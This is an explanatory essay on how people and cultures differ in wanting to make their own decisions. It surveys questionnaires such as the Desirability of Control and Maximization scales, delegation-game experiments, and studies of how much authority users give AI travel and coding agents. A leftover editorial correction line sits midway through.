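# How the wish to keep one's own decisions varies between people and cultures

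## What it means to keep a decision

People differ in how much they want to make their own decisions and in how readily they hand them to someone else. Psychologists have tried to measure these differences with questionnaires, economists with experiments that test how much people will pay to stay in charge, and cultural psychologists by comparing people who grew up with different ideas of what a person is. Most of this research concerns choices left to other people. It is now relevant to machines too, because AI agents (programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) have begun to make purchases that people used to make themselves.

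For example, someone who wants a week in Lisbon can ask an AI agent to list flights and hotels, to put together one booking and wait for approval, or to book the trip outright. The last option is recent. *What is Agentic AI* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer in November 2025, still described such tools as unable to book independently. A year later Booking Holdings (2026), which owns Booking.com, announced that its agent Vayo could book every part of a trip. According to *Booking.com母公司推AI訂位功能 連競爭對手商品都能代訂* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, Vayo either orders through a supplier's computer systems or uses the supplier's website as a person would. If a supplier refuses third-party bookings, Vayo sends the traveller to the supplier's own site to pay.

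A decision right is the authority to settle a matter, not just advise on it. An agent that lists forty flights has only given advice, even if the order of the list strongly pushes the traveller toward the first one. Delegation means handing a decision right to another person or to an AI system, as a traveller does by typing "book whatever is cheapest". Default authority is what an AI system may decide without asking, unless the user changes the setting.

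### From advice to action without approval

Engineers have drawn ladders of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. A newer ladder comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who name each of five steps after the role left to the user. For the Lisbon trip the steps would run roughly like this:

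1. Operator: the traveller plans the trip and the agent helps when called, for instance by summarizing hotel reviews.
2. Collaborator: traveller and agent draft the plan together and split the work, and the traveller can take over any part of it.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work, but asks along the way whether a sea view matters more than a low price.
4. Approver: the agent picks the flight and the hotel and stops only for a yes before it pays, or when it lacks something such as a password.
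5. Observer: the agent books everything. The traveller can watch, and can switch it off, but has no other say.

At the fourth step, the agent makes much of the decision by choosing which one of several hundred hotels the approver sees, although the traveller formally keeps the decision because the agent pays for nothing without a yes. Feng and colleagues draw the same contrast with an agent that writes a report. At the consultant step it may ask what the user wants from the report, while at the approver step it picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. They also worry that users who have stopped paying attention will rubber-stamp things they never meant to approve.

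How much a person decides also depends on how much each approval covers. Fortune (2026) reported that Glenn Fogel, the head of Booking Holdings, envisions a single approval that would rebook a trip, refund the cancelled leg and order a rental car. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes a trial in which an agent found, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight. The user first approved the exact booking and amount. A mismatch between the approval and the transaction would have stopped the payment, and any further purchase needed a new approval. Both arrangements belong on the fourth step, but the trial leaves the traveller considerably more to decide.

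Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's place on the ladder is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can still be required to ask before every action. Someone therefore chooses a product's default authority, and that person need not be the user or even the agent's maker. PhocusWire reported that many partners of the travel technology firm HTS want explicit human authorization whenever an agent books something or takes a payment. The airline United went further and restricted AI agents from booking its flights, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules (Campbell, 2026, *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*). A traveller who would happily delegate the whole trip may therefore still have to approve or make some bookings personally.

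### Wanting to decide, and what it gets confused with

A traveller might leave the agent on its most cautious setting for some reason other than wanting to decide. Studies of "control" often treat four things as one, though they can vary separately.

The wish to decide is a preference about who makes the decision. The nearest established trait is desirability of control, which is how strongly a person wants to control the events of their life. Locus of control, by contrast, is a belief about whether one can influence outcomes. People with an internal locus think outcomes depend on their own actions, while people with an external locus attribute them to luck or to other people. The wish to decide also differs from an appetite for options, since a person can want many options and still let someone else choose. Trust in a delegate is a judgement about a particular person or firm, and it can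 change after a single bad experience.

The wish to decide is separate from a sense of control, competence, a liking for many options, and trust, as a trip to Lisbon can illustrate. A man who believes that fares and delays are pure luck may still insist on picking his own flight. His sister knows how to find a cheap fare, but finds the job so tedious that she would give it to anyone competent. A friend of theirs wants to choose the hotel personally, but from three candidates rather than three hundred. Another traveller trusts the software agent completely and expects it to find a better hotel, but keeps the booking because much of the pleasure of a holiday is in planning it. Someone who has no wish to plan but distrusts the software will give the job to a cousin, and the agent can't distinguish that refusal from a wish to decide.

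Survey figures are unclear in the same way. The Oman Observer article cites research by Skift, a travel industry publication, in which more than 90% of travellers said they highly trusted travel information generated by AI, while 2% were ready to let AI book or modify plans. Some of this gap may come from a lack of trust rather than a wish to decide, since people who trust a program's summary of hotels may not yet trust it with a credit card.

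Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, kept the parts more separate. They collected about a thousand survey responses on 100 tasks from online workers in the United States. Respondents rated a task's difficulty, its risk and their trust in an AI to do it. When they imagined doing the task themselves, they also rated their own motivation. They then chose how much of the task an AI should do, from nothing to everything. Trust correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, while motivation had no statistically reliable correlation with it.

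That seems to count against the idea that a wish to decide matters in its own right, but these questions alone are not enough to reject that idea.

[Correction: the paragraph just above came out garbled. Please replace it with the one that follows.]

The motivation questions asked whether the task would be fun, worth mastering or valuable. A person can hate packing and still want to decide what goes in the bag, so this result may be weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that a wish to decide matters in its own right.

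Respondents who imagined doing a task themselves also agreed very little about how much of it to hand over. Lubars and Tan put agreement among these respondents at 0.063, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner were among the most disputed tasks. Since each response covered a single task, the figures cannot show whether someone who keeps one decision tends to keep others.

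Making a decision oneself has instrumental value when it brings a better result, as when a traveller knows better than any agent which neighbourhood will suit. Its intrinsic value is what a person would give up to make the decision even if the result were no better. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) used a delegation game in which the delegate was another person, and found that most subjects placed intrinsic value on deciding.

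### Two models of the self

Cultural psychologists doubt that deciding for oneself means the same thing everywhere. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes two cultural models of what a person is. In the independent model, people see themselves as unique individuals, separate from others and from their surroundings. They act on their own goals, desires and feelings, and try to change their surroundings to match. In the interdependent model, people see themselves as connected to others and to their surroundings. They work out what others think and what the situation requires, and adjust accordingly.

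On the first model, choosing the hotel in Lisbon is a small act of self-expression. On the second, a good traveller may be the daughter who notices that her mother wants to stay near the cathedral, and either books a hotel there or lets her mother book. The daughter still has a will of her own, and deferring to her mother does not imply that she would let software choose, because her tie is to her mother.

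Ge and colleagues summarize earlier research that found the independent model more typical of European Americans, the interdependent model more typical of Chinese people, and a mixture of both among African Americans. These are averages and do not describe every member of a culture. Ge and colleagues attribute the models to social and historical circumstances, and note that some regions of China are more independent than others.

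### Averages, spread and overlap

An average is a poorer guide to any one person when people vary widely around it. For example, eight travellers from two invented countries might rate from 0 to 10 how much they want to book their own trips, and report whether they booked their last trip themselves.

| Country | Wish to decide | Booked the last trip personally |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | yes |
| A | 6 | yes |
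| A | 6 | no |
| A | 2 | yes |
| B | 8 | yes |
| B | 4 | no |
| B | 4 | no |
| B | 0 | no |

Country A averages 6, country B averages 4, and all eight people together average 5. The standard deviation measures how far people typically lie from the average. The squared distances from 5 average 9, and the square root of 9 gives a standard deviation of 3. The two countries differ by 2 points, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. Stating the gap this way lets researchers compare results from questionnaires with different scales.

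A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they rise together exactly). Here, the correlation between the wish to decide and booking personally is 0.5. The four travellers who booked personally average 6.5 on the wish to decide, and the four who did not average 3.5. But one traveller with a score of 2 booked personally, perhaps out of distrust, and one with a score of 6 did not.

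The between-group share is the fraction of all variation in a measure that lies between group averages rather than among people in the same group. The total variation is the 9 from above. If every traveller scored their own country's average, each would lie 1 point from the overall average of 5, and the variation would be 1. The between-group share is therefore one-ninth, or about 11%, and the other 89% lies among people of the same country. The gap of two-thirds of a standard deviation and the share of 11% describe the same eight people, although the first sounds large and the second small. The highest scorer in country B scores above three of the four people in country A.

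A company that releases an AI agent worldwide has to choose how much the agent may decide by default before it knows who the user is. In spring 2025 Booking.com surveyed 37,325 people in 33 markets for *The Global AI Sentiment Report* (2025), and 12% said they were comfortable with AI making decisions independently. The figure was 36% in India, according to Hospibuz's *India among the most AI-positive countries globally* (2025), and 7% in Canada, according to Travelpress' *Booking.com report offers insights on Canadian and global travellers’ use of AI*. Separate national defaults would still be wrong for many people in both countries, since most Indian respondents did not say they were comfortable and some Canadians did. Comfort also depends on both how much people want to decide for themselves and how much they trust the AI.

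Users can change a default. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by the AI company Anthropic in which experienced users of its coding agent had shifted from approving each action toward automatic approval, while interrupting more often when something looked unusual. These users may have learned to delegate through experience, or the people who kept using the agent may have been readier to delegate from the start. Either way, new users begin with whatever the company chose. Cobus Kok, who develops the travel agency Priceline's AI agent, told the New York Times in 2025, "We don't yet have a view on how much autonomy customers may want." Customers may want different amounts, in which case any single default could take decisions away from some users and press unwanted ones on others.

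## Questionnaires about control and what they predict

A company could ask new customers how much they like to be in charge before deciding what its AI agent may do without asking. Psychologists have had questionnaires of this kind for decades, but the answers may not help the company much in predicting what customers want to delegate. The questionnaires deal with life in general, and the best-known ones measure people's beliefs about control rather than their wish for it.

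### Wanting control

Researchers usually measure the wish to keep one's own decisions with the Desirability of Control Scale, which the psychologists Jerry Burger and Harris Cooper introduced in 1979. Respondents rate how well each of 20 statements describes them, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some statements are directly about decisions, such as "I enjoy making my own decisions." Others are about leading a group, giving orders or avoiding other drivers' mistakes. Agreeing with a few of the statements, such as "Others usually know what is best for me," indicates a weaker wish for control, so researchers reverse those ratings, counting a 7 as a 1, before adding up the total. Totals range from 20 to 140, and a higher total means a stronger wish for control.

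McCutcheon (2000), in *The Desirability of Control Scale*, reports an average of 100.5 for Burger and Cooper's 453 psychology students, with a standard deviation of 11.8. That is about 5 per statement, where 4 is the midpoint. A student one standard deviation below the average would still score about 89, above the 80 points that come from marking 4 throughout. Most "low" scorers therefore want control a little less than their classmates do, and few want to give it up.

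Any such scale has to give consistent results. When Burger and Cooper tested the same people twice, six weeks apart, the two sets of scores had a correlation of about .75. They also measured internal consistency, the extent to which people who agree with one statement agree with the others. Alpha, the usual index of this, was about .80. Some twenty years later, McCutcheon found alphas of .78 and .76 in two groups of adults around Orlando, Florida.

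Alpha rises with the number of statements in a scale as well as with how closely they agree, so an alpha of .80 does not necessarily mean close agreement. If a scale has k statements and any two of them correlate r on average, alpha is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With 20 statements, an average correlation of only .17 gives an alpha of .80. People who agree strongly with one statement may therefore be lukewarm about many of the others. Burger and Cooper's own analysis grouped the statements into five factors: a general desire for control, decisiveness, preparing to prevent trouble, avoiding dependence on others, and leadership. (Translated versions do not always divide the same way.) A man who drives defensively and likes to chair meetings can get a high score from those habits and still be glad to let an agent pick his hotel.

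One statement, which expresses a wish to push daily decisions off on someone else, comes very close to describing delegation. In McCutcheon's second group, of 109 adults, answers to it correlated only .06 with the rest of the scale, the lowest of the twenty statements. This may be partly chance, because the statement about other drivers had the lowest correlation in the first group. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that the total score shows how ready a person is to delegate.

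The total does seem to reflect something other people can see. McCutcheon had graduate students recruit acquaintances and use a written description to name in advance any who were clearly high or low in the desire for control. The 30 people they named as high averaged 109.5, and the 15 named as low averaged 90.5. A similar attempt with likely and unlikely leaders produced a smaller gap, 104.3 against 98.7, which could easily have arisen by chance.

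There is also evidence that the scale predicts behaviour under social pressure. Burger (1987), in *Desire for Control and Conformity to a Perceived Norm*, had 71 students read an editorial proposing that college athletes need not meet academic requirements. Half also read survey figures showing that most students backed the plan. Low scorers agreed with the editorial more if they had seen the figures (23.7 points against 18.5), while high scorers agreed less (16.4 against 20.8). Only the difference between high and low scorers who had seen the figures was statistically reliable, so the experiment is better evidence that high scorers resist a majority than that they turn against it.

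In a second experiment, Burger asked 40 students to rate ten newspaper cartoons chosen for being unfunny. Some students rated the cartoons alone. Others gave their ratings after hearing generous ones from three people who posed as fellow students but worked for Burger. Low scorers' ratings averaged 44 out of 100 alone and 73 in company, while high scorers' averaged 49 alone and 62 in company. Both groups gave way, but high scorers did so by less than half as much, and a third experiment repeated the result. The groups were small, with about ten students in each. Students in these experiments always kept the right to decide, so the results show how far other people's opinions swayed them, not whether they would hand over a decision.

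### Believing one has control

The psychologist Julian Rotter developed the idea of locus of control in the 1950s and 1960s, when clinicians were trying to understand why new experiences change some people's behaviour more than others'. His answer, as Caliendo, Cobb-Clark and colleagues (2023) summarize it in *Locus of Control and the Preference for Agency*, was that a reward or punishment changes people's expectations more if they believe their own behaviour caused it. Rotter's questionnaire places everyone on a single scale from internal to external, and people who attribute what happens to them to luck, fate or powerful people all score at the external end.

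The psychologist Hanna Levenson thought the external end of Rotter's scale lumped different people together. Her 24-statement questionnaire, from the 1970s, gives separate scores for internal control, the belief that powerful others run one's life, and the belief that chance does ("To a great extent my life is controlled by accidental happenings"). A traveller who thinks that airlines decide how a holiday turns out and one who blames the weather would both count as external on Rotter's scale, but they might delegate for different reasons. The first has reason to want a delegate who can stand up to an airline, while the second may think it matters little who makes the booking.

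Neither questionnaire measures whether people want control. A traveller can believe that fares depend on luck and still insist on picking his own flight. But the desire for control is somewhat related to beliefs about what determines events. Hass (2019), in *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, gave both the Desirability of Control Scale and Levenson's questionnaire to 349 students in the United States. Desire for control correlated .32 with internal control, −.22 with the belief in powerful others and −.26 with the belief in chance.

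If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .32 means that about 60% of the people in the upper half on wanting control are also in the upper half on believing they have it. The other 40% want control more than most people do but believe less strongly than most that they have it.

In the research Burger reviews, people who scored high on the desirability of control scale were more prone than low scorers to depressed mood when they saw that they could not control something important. They were also more prone to the illusion of control, the belief that they could influence outcomes nobody can influence, such as the result of a gamble. Wanting control can therefore lead people to believe they have it, which may be one reason the two correlate. A researcher who finds that people with an internal locus of control like to make decisions has to check whether they simply overrate what their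 decisions achieve.

### What deciding is worth in points

Caliendo and colleagues, who are economists, tested that question with money at stake. They used the delegation game that Bartling, Fehr and Herz had devised to measure the intrinsic value of a decision right. The delegates were other people, not machines. Suppose a woman expects 100 points if she makes a decision herself, and will let someone else make it only if she can expect at least 110. She would give up 10 points to stay in charge, so the decision right has an intrinsic value of 10 to her. If she would let someone else decide for an expected 95 points, the value is −5, because she would give up 5 points to avoid making the decision.

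Getting honest figures like these out of people takes some care. In the game, one player is the principal, who starts with the decision right, and the other is the agent, who may receive it. The first of the ten rounds in the published design goes like this:

1. Both players look at two projects. If project A succeeds, the principal gets 220 points and the agent 190. If project B succeeds, the amounts are the other way round. If a project fails, each player gets 100.
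2. Each player privately picks a project and an "effort" from 0 to 100, which is simply a number. The number is the project's percentage chance of success, and it has a price: an effort of 60 costs 36 points, and in general an effort of e costs e²/100.
3. The principal also names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent decide. She does not know what effort the agent has picked and cannot influence it.
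4. If the agent's effort reaches her minimum, the agent's project and effort count, and the agent pays for the effort. Otherwise the principal's project and effort count, and she pays.
5. After ten rounds, each with a new partner and none with any news of the result, the principal sees the gambles that her own choices produced. They come in random order and without any hint of their origin. For each one she states the smallest sure payment she would accept in its place.

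Her best course in the third step is to set the minimum effort at the point where she no longer minds who decides. If she sets it higher, she will keep some decisions she would rather have given away, and if she sets it lower, she will give away some she would rather have kept. Trust mostly doesn't matter, because an agent who offers less than the minimum doesn't get the decision, so she never has to rely on the agent's goodwill.

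The fifth step accounts for differences in how people feel about risk. Suppose that in the first round she picks project A with an effort of 60, and sets a minimum effort of 40 for the agent, who will pick project B. If she decides, she has a 60% chance of 184 points (220 less 36 deducted for her effort) and a 40% chance of 64. If the agent decides, she has a 40% chance of 190 and a 60% chance of 100. Both gambles average 136 points, so judging by the averages alone, she seems to attach no value to deciding.

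But the agent's gamble is safer, since its worst outcome is 100 and not 64. The smallest sure payment a person would accept in place of a gamble is the gamble's certainty equivalent. A cautious principal might put it at 130 for the agent's gamble and 122 for her own. Her minimum of 40 then means that she finds deciding and delegating equally attractive, although the agent's gamble is worth 8 points more to her. Those 8 points are the intrinsic value of the decision right:

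intrinsic value = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery − certainty equivalent of the control lottery

Caliendo and colleagues ran the game with students at Australian universities. The main analysis covers 139 principals and excludes a few who rushed the questionnaire or gave valuations that made no sense. On average, the principals valued the delegation lotteries 31% more highly than the control lotteries. For 90% of them the average difference was above zero, however small, meaning that they valued control for itself. In the original experiment by Bartling and colleagues, the difference was positive for 83% of principals and averaged about 14%.

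The raw choices support the same conclusion. With the payoffs of the ten rounds, a principal who cared only about average winnings would, on average, invest an effort of 66 in their own project and demand 48 from the agent before handing over control. The students invested almost the same effort, 65, but demanded 60 from the agent.

Before the game, the students rated seven statements about control over their lives, such as "I have little control over the things that happen to me." The ratings form a short locus of control index, scored from 7 to 49, which differs from Rotter's and Levenson's questionnaires. The difference between the two certainty equivalents was 5.1 percentage points larger for each standard deviation a student scored toward the internal end, though anything from about 1 to 9 points would fit the data.

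Caliendo and colleagues checked whether internal students merely overrated their own influence. Dice settled whether a project succeeded, and the students could pay up to 30 points to roll the dice themselves instead of leaving it to a research assistant. It makes no difference who rolls, so an offer to pay is a sign of the illusion of control. Sixty percent offered nothing. Those who offered more did value decision rights more highly, but when Caliendo and colleagues allowed for the offers, the figure for locus of control only fell from 5.1 to 4.4 points, a change well within the range of chance. It was 5.2 when they also allowed for intelligence, attitudes to risk and the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits.

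A separate group of 147 principals played without knowing whether effort affected success. Internal students in this group were no more optimistic about their chances than external students, and no surer of their estimates. So at least in this setting, where effort was a number rather than hard work, a questionnaire about beliefs predicted how much people liked to decide but not what they expected to gain. Caliendo and colleagues suggest that people may value a decision more if they think decisions have consequences. That is plausible, but the experimenters could not assign anyone a locus of control, so a third characteristic may explain both people's locus of control and how much they like to decide. Desire for control is an obvious candidate, but the students did not fill in the scale that measures it.

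The link came from the women, among whom each standard deviation toward the internal end went with valuing decision rights 6.4 to 8.6 percentage points more, depending on which other factors the analysis included. Among the men the figure was close to zero. Women also valued decision rights about 10 points more than men did overall, whereas Ferreira and colleagues, who ran the game in France and Japan, had found no difference between the sexes. Caliendo and colleagues made no prediction about gender and call this part of their work exploratory. The difference between women and men in the strength of the link was statistically reliable only in the fuller of their two analyses, so it needs to be replicated before it can bear much weight.

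The students averaged 23 years of age, most were women, and nearly two-thirds had come from abroad. The game is also far from daily life. The agent was another student with a stake in the outcome, and usually one who preferred the other project. For this reason, the lotteries in the fifth step included a payment to another participant, so feelings about someone else's winnings would affect both sides of the comparison. An AI agent has no winnings to resent or welcome. Some of the 31% may reflect a dislike of being under another person's decision, in which case people would give up less to keep a decision from a machine, but they might equally give up more.

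### When the delegate is a machine

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) report two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. They asked each participant separately about delegating to an AI and to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the delegates performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that reluctance to use algorithms may stem less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for deciding. The greater willingness to delegate to the AI is evidence against a special aversion to machines. It is weaker evidence that people prefer to decide, since people who are too confident in their own judgement would underuse any delegate, whether or not they enjoyed deciding.

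If people have a general preference for making their own decisions, questionnaires about control should show who has more of it. But it isn't clear whether people who believe in their own influence would use AI more or less than others. They may keep decisions away from an AI for the same reason they keep them from a human, or they may see the AI as a tool that extends their influence and use it freely. Caliendo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on decision aids that fits both ideas. People who believed in their own influence relied less than others on a statistical model and more on their own judgement, unless they had helped to develop the model.

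Very few researchers have given people either kind of questionnaire together with a real choice to let a machine decide. The closest is Hass, whose second study gave both scales to 244 students and then showed them 100 photographs of skin blemishes, about half of them cancerous. For each photograph the students chose between judging it themselves and letting an automated system judge it. If they chose the system, its verdict stood, so this was delegation and not advice. They saw the correct answer after every photograph, and Hass told them that a gift card of up to eight dollars depended on their performance. (Everyone who finished in fact got the full amount.)

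The students delegated a little over a third of the photographs. Many of them may have delegated sensibly, because students were right 67% of the time on the photographs they kept, while the system was right on 60% of the full set. Hass regards this as too little delegation, because an earlier group of students had been right less than 60% of the time on 56 of the photographs. Personal characteristics, including desire for control, locus of control, the Big Five and several other traits, did not significantly predict how often students used the system.

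A strong link between desire for control and delegation would almost certainly have appeared in the data, but a weak one could have gone unnoticed. With a reliability of .80, measurement error would reduce a true correlation of .30 only to about .27, and a sample of 244 has roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of .18. Even the questionnaires about trust in automation, which are much closer to the task, correlated only .16 and .14 with the students' choices.

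The scales did predict what people said about automation. Earlier research had led Hass to expect less trust from people with a strong desire for control, but in the first group of 349 students, they reported more. The correlation was .24 on one measure of trust in automation and .18 on another. An internal locus of control was also associated with more trust, and a belief in chance with less. *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* (2025) similarly linked an internal locus of control to greater acceptance of AI. PsyPost, a psychology news site, gives its sample as 281 people from the United Kingdom and 281 from Arab countries. These results fit the idea of AI as a tool. Attitudes can still be a misleading guide to default authority, since the students in Hass's second study who trusted automation more were only slightly more willing to let it decide.

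Other experiments test a related question, how people respond to advice. *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans* (Sharan and Romano, 2020) reports an experiment in which 171 volunteers guessed whether a hidden card was higher or lower than the one before it. Of these, 113 saw a suggestion each time, which they believed came from either earlier players or an AI. People with a more internal locus of control made guesses that matched the suggestions slightly less often, whichever the source, which Sharan and Romano interpret as a sign of greater self-reliance. The link was weak. If there were no real relation, chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 8% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%.

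It is also hard to learn from this task who follows an AI more, because players showed little sign of following it at all. The suggestions were random, so a player who ignored them would still agree with about five out of ten. On average, players agreed with 5.0 of the AI's suggestions and 4.6 of the human ones. They also had nothing at stake beyond the fun of guessing right.

Carstensen, Jacquet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Locus of Control and Big Five Personality Traits Account for Individual Differences*, used a larger sample and Levenson's three scores. Participants played a computer game in which they moved a box to catch falling stars. At times the software secretly disturbed the box's movements or helped it catch stars. After each ten-second round, participants rated how much control they had had, from 1 to 7. They then saw a rating supposedly from another player and could change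 their own. These other players were fictitious, and the software randomly set whether their ratings agreed with the participant's.

Players moved toward the other rating 27% of the time. Carstensen and colleagues expected internal people to do so less, and people who believe in powerful others to do so more. Neither prediction held among the 525 players in this analysis, who thought the feedback came from humans. A questionnaire about control did predict yielding in Burger's experiments with the cartoons, but Burger measured the wish for control, while Carstensen and colleagues measured the belief in it. Only the wish gives a person a motive to resist. The judgements also differed. People may think that a stranger can tell them little about how much control they felt, but that a stranger's laugh is some evidence that a cartoon is funny.

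Carstensen and colleagues had left out the players who suspected that the feedback came from bots. When they included these players, for a total of 811, people with a stronger belief in powerful others did yield more often, though the effect was small. The researchers say that such people might respond differently to a machine, but that the trait might just as well predict who becomes suspicious.

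Even a clear correlation between locus of control and AI use would not show which came first. *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control* (Fu, Antone and colleagues, 2025) measured the trait with four questions before and after 462 Americans wrote a summary for their LinkedIn profile, most of them with an AI that offered to finish their sentences. People with jobs moved toward the internal end by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and people without jobs moved toward the external end by 0.03. These shifts are small, and the writing task itself may have caused them, because the groups that wrote with AI did not differ significantly from the group that wrote without it. Still, answers to a questionnaire about control can change within minutes, and months of delegating to an agent might change them further.

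A simpler reason the scales do so poorly with machines may be that a total score sums up a person's whole life, while someone deciding whether to delegate has one task in mind. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that willingness to delegate to AI agents depends heavily on the task. People wanted more automation where they trusted the AI, had already used it for that task or expected to save money, and less where they feared losing something personally fulfilling. They also distinguished between how much of the work the AI should do, who should lead and who should have the final say, which a total score cannot capture. In their written answers, many were happy for an AI to do large parts of a task as long as a human kept oversight or the final decision.

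Schaap, a communication researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, reached a compatible result with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features instead of rating each feature alone. How people traded control against benefits depended on the context. A woman who scores 115 on the Desirability of Control Scale might therefore let an agent renew her insurance every year but never let it choose a restaurant. To find out whether her score predicts what she would delegate to AI, researchers would have to watch the same people delegate, or refuse to, across many different decisions. Having them judge a hundred photographs of skin would not be enough, because that repeats the same decision.

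## Searching for the best option or settling for a good one

Questionnaires about control don't measure how a person chooses. Psychologists call people who search for the best option maximizers, and people who take the first option that is good enough satisficers. This difference in decision style could affect how much people rely on AI, but the direction isn't obvious. A traveller who reads every review before booking a hotel might refuse to delegate because they think nobody else would search as thoroughly, or might gladly delegate to an AI that does.

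### When to stop looking

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s as a criticism of the theory that people compare all their options and pick the best. He argued that people have too many options and too little capacity to process them. *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (Schwartz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) describes Simon's satisficer as needing only a rough scale of how satisfying things are and a threshold for what is acceptable. The satisficer looks at options one after another and takes the first that passes the threshold. A satisficer who later happens to find a better option can switch to it, and so may get close to the best without looking for it.

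Some arithmetic helps explain why this can be a good way to choose. Suppose that a hotel in Lisbon may be worth anything from 0 to 100 points to a traveller, with every value equally likely, and that studying one hotel costs her 2 points in time and effort. She has found a hotel worth r. The next one has a (100 − r)/100 chance of being better, and if it is better, the improvement averages (100 − r)/2 points. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain from looking at one more hotel. She should stop when this gain falls to the cost of looking:

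(100 − r)² / 200 = 2, so r = 80

One hotel in five is worth at least 80, so she will look at five on average. The hotel she takes will be worth 90 on average, or 80 after subtracting 10 points for the search. If she looked at 30 hotels and took the best, it would be worth about 97 on average, but subtracting 60 points for the search would leave about 37.

Simon's satisficer doesn't do this calculation and may choose the threshold badly. Setting it too low does little harm here, since a threshold of 60 still leaves her with 75 points. A threshold of 95 leaves her with only 57.5, because she has to look at 20 hotels on average to find one that good. The right amount of searching depends heavily on how much effort it takes. If studying a hotel subtracted only 0.02 points, the best threshold would be 98, and she would look at 50 hotels on average. Someone who looks at 50 hotels may be determined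 to find the very best one, or may just find looking quick and easy.

### The Maximization Scale

Simon thought that nobody really maximizes. Schwartz and colleagues proposed instead that people differ, and wrote the Maximization Scale to measure the difference. Respondents rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with 13 statements, such as "I never settle for second best" and "Renting videos is really difficult." Others describe flicking through television channels while trying to watch one programme, and struggling to choose a present for a friend.

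In all, 1,747 people in seven groups answered the questions: students in the United States and Canada, health workers at a seminar, people at a train station and people waiting for jury duty. The average score was 3.88. The scores seem fairly stable. When 102 students took the test four times over nine months, their later scores correlated between .73 and .82 with their first.

Maximizers were more prone to regret. Maximizing correlated .52 with scores on a separate five-statement regret scale, which covers, for instance, whether people wonder what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Maximizing also correlated −.25 with happiness and .34 with depression. When Schwartz and colleagues controlled for regret, the correlation with happiness shrank to −.08 and the correlation with depression to .19. Regret may therefore partly explain why maximizers are less happy, though unhappy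 people may also be more inclined to regret things.

Maximizing was less strongly linked to satisfaction with a particular purchase. Schwartz and colleagues asked 401 Canadian students to recall something they had recently bought for around $5 or $500. Students who scored higher on maximizing remembered considering more products and taking longer to decide. They were also less pleased with what they had bought, though the correlation was only −.16.

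People can feel worse about a choice without having chosen worse. *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (Cheek and Schwartz, 2016) cites research on college seniors looking for work, in which maximizers found jobs paying about $7,500 more than satisficers did but were less satisfied. The students in these studies made their own choices, so the results are not direct evidence about delegation to people or to AI.

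### Standards, search or difficulty

The statements about second best, television channels and renting videos don't obviously measure the same thing. The scale's alpha was .71, which for 13 statements implies an average correlation of only about .16 between any two. Cheek and Schwartz describe a later analysis of answers from more than 5,000 people that divided the statements into high standards, searching for alternatives, and difficulty in deciding. Searching and difficulty were both associated with regret and lower satisfaction with life, and difficulty was also associated with depression. High standards were associated with regret but not with depression, unhappiness or dissatisfaction. A high total could therefore come from someone who has high standards and is content with life, or from someone who finds it very hard to choose.

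Researchers responded with new questionnaires, which disagree about what to keep:

| Questionnaire | High standards or wanting the best | Searching and comparing | Difficulty in deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximization Scale (2002) | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximizing Tendency Scale (2008) | yes | partly | no |
| Maximization Inventory (2012) | no | yes | yes |
| Seven-item Maximizing Tendency Scale (2015) | yes | no | no |

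The Maximization Inventory also measures satisficing separately, so a low score on maximizing no longer makes someone a satisficer. It leaves out high standards because Rim, Turner and colleagues (2011) found, in *Studies of the dimensionality, correlates, and meaning of measures*, that statements about standards were only weakly related to the other statements and were associated with better well-being.

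Cheek and Schwartz object that researchers have based their definition of maximizing on statistics. In their view, maximizing without wanting the best makes no sense. They define a maximizer as someone who aims to choose the best option and pursues that goal by searching for and comparing alternatives. They therefore treat difficulty in deciding as a cause or a result of maximizing, not a part of it. Cheek and Goebel (2020), in *What does it mean to maximize?*, also argue against including difficulty. For Cheek and Schwartz, high standards are not enough to make someone a maximizer either. The traveller who holds out for a hotel worth 95 has very high standards, but she is a satisficer because she stops as soon as she finds one.

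If being a maximizer means both wanting the best option and searching extensively for it, having both traits should predict something that the two do not predict separately. *Who are Maximizers, Really?* (2018), a conference poster, tested this for 16 outcomes and found no such effect. Measuring the two traits separately therefore seems wiser than sorting people into maximizers and satisficers.

Researchers can also measure search without a questionnaire. *Maximizers Abandon More Before Decisions, Regret More After Decisions* (2025) used 2022 shopping records from Taobao, China's largest e-commerce platform, to measure how closely individual customers followed a maximizing strategy. Customers who followed it more closely were more likely to give up before deciding and to regret what they bought. Such records avoid the problem of faulty memory, but, as the hotel example suggests, it is hard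 to tell from them whether a customer must have the best or finds browsing easy.

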